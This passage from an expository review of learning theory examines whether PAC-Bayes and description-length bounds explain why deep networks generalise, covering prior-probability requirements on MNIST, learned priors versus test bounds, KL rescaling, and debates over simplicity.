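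How much more likely? Suppose the prior puts probability q on networks with no training errors, and the other networks are so poor that they contribute almost nothing to Z. Then Z is about q. With the best choice of λ, a guarantee of G requires

q ≥ exp(−2nG²)/δ.

For 60,000 examples, G = 1.5% and δ = 0.035, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove a version that allows for networks that make some errors on the training data. In that version, the prior must put a probability of more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on networks with a training error below 1.65%.

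These probabilities are tiny, but far larger than an uninformed prior would give. For MNIST, a model that guesses every digit at random has a chance below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of reaching that training error. Suppose instead that the prior already sorted the digits into 20 equal groups, each containing only one kind of digit, so that only each group's label had to be guessed. The chance of guessing every label correctly would still be only about 10⁻²⁰.

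However, the requirement depends heavily on which bound we use. Catoni's bound in this form is loose when the training error is close to zero. With the kl bound, the same 1.5% guarantee requires a prior probability of only about 10⁻³⁹⁰ on networks with no training errors, or about 10⁻²¹ if the best networks have a training error of 1%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less, and add that an uninformed prior could fail to meet even a requirement of 10⁻³⁰⁰. The figure of 5.3 × 10⁻¹² is therefore specific to one bound, but the guarantee depends on the prior whichever bound we use. With random labels and ten classes, the average prior probability of a perfect fit to 60,000 examples is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, whatever the prior. A useful guarantee means that the prior gives an enormously higher probability to fitting the real labels, and the bound does not explain why.

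One common answer is to learn the prior from part of the data, but this leaves the prior's own success unexplained. A plain test of the prior's network on the remaining examples also gave a better guarantee in thirteen of the fourteen published cases mentioned earlier. Four of the fourteen show the size of the differences, including Electricity, the one exception:

| Data and network | PAC-Bayes guarantee | Test bound | Error on the remaining examples |
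|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, half the data for the prior | 29.0% | 25.8% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% of the data for the prior | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The comparison does not cover priors that favour compressible networks and use no training data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight guarantees with such a prior, but credit the idea of compression rather than PAC-Bayes itself. The 16.6% figure for CIFAR-10 supports Wilson's explanation only to the extent that the prior did not learn from the training images.

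García-Pérez and colleagues are more pessimistic. They left out learned priors because they regard them as a complicated form of the usual split into training and test data. Without learned priors, their best guarantees were weak, which they attribute to a KL term that they think grows with the number of parameters. They consider it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its current state can explain why deep learning works. Picard-Weibel and colleagues' theorem suggests that the guarantees were weak partly because of the Gaussian posteriors. For the best posterior, the KL term is a divergence between two distributions over a single number, the training error, however many parameters the network has.

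The rescaling that changes a network's norm but not its predictions can also increase the KL divergence between a Gaussian posterior and the prior. For example, a hidden unit might have one incoming and one outgoing weight, each with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and a posterior of mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The KL divergence is then 4.6. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing one by 10 raises the divergence to 54, even though the posterior still produces the same functions with the same probabilities.

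In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) remove some of this waste by searching for the rescaling with the smallest divergence. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this typically cut the KL term to about a quarter of its original size and the bounds to about half, which made some vacuous bounds useful. They also show that a description of the network that ignores rescaling would give a divergence at least as small, but computing that divergence is generally intractable. Better calculations can therefore tighten the guarantee considerably, but only up to the limit that the prior sets.

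### Simple classes and simple models

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a different objection, which would remain even if the bounds were tight. They point out that classical theory favours simple classes of models, not simple individual models. Newer accounts say that training selects a simple model from a very large class, where "simple" may mean that the model is smooth, has a small norm, or has low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it). According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no comparable theorem connects the simplicity of a single model to a small gap, and the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

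The description-length bound seems to be a counterexample, since its penalty applies to a single model. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to how much structure real data sets have. The explanation therefore depends on a claim about the data that is not part of the theorem.

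This objection has little force when the bound is used to certify a network. After training, anyone can measure the training error and the size of the compressed file, and the bound holds without assuming that the world is simple. It requires only independent examples and a description language chosen in advance. The assumption of simplicity matters when we try to explain why the file turned out to be small, which no one could have predicted from the theorem alone before training.

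In Wilson's account, large networks generalise because they tend towards functions with short descriptions, and real data tend to have short descriptions too. Wilson suggests that flat solutions, which are easier to compress, take up a growing share of the weight space as a network gets larger, so training is more likely to end in one. On this view the details of the optimiser matter little. As evidence, Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full training set did nearly as well as training on the usual small batches, and others in which researchers got competitive test results by drawing weights at random until they found a set with low training loss. But Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks tend more strongly towards functions with short descriptions. And D'Angelo and colleagues' experiments with different initial learning rates showed that the optimiser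 sometimes matters.

Sterkenburg and colleagues do not dispute that networks have such a preference, but they ask why it should suit the data. They think that saying the world is simple explains little, particularly if the main evidence for this is that machine learning succeeds. Alternatively, people may create some of the simplicity when they collect, classify and standardise data. This is less plausible for language models, whose training text is largely left as people wrote it.

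Some explanations are limited to one kind of data. Batterman and Woodward argue that photographs have statistical regularities, including power-law correlations, that deep networks are well suited to finding. Teney and colleagues report that standard networks' preference for simplicity is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to other tasks, such as learning from tables. Limiting an explanation in this way specifies the distributions on which a bound should be tight, as Gastpar and colleagues' theorems require. Such an explanation is also easier to test than one based on a general preference for simplicity, because it predicts where large networks should generalise badly.
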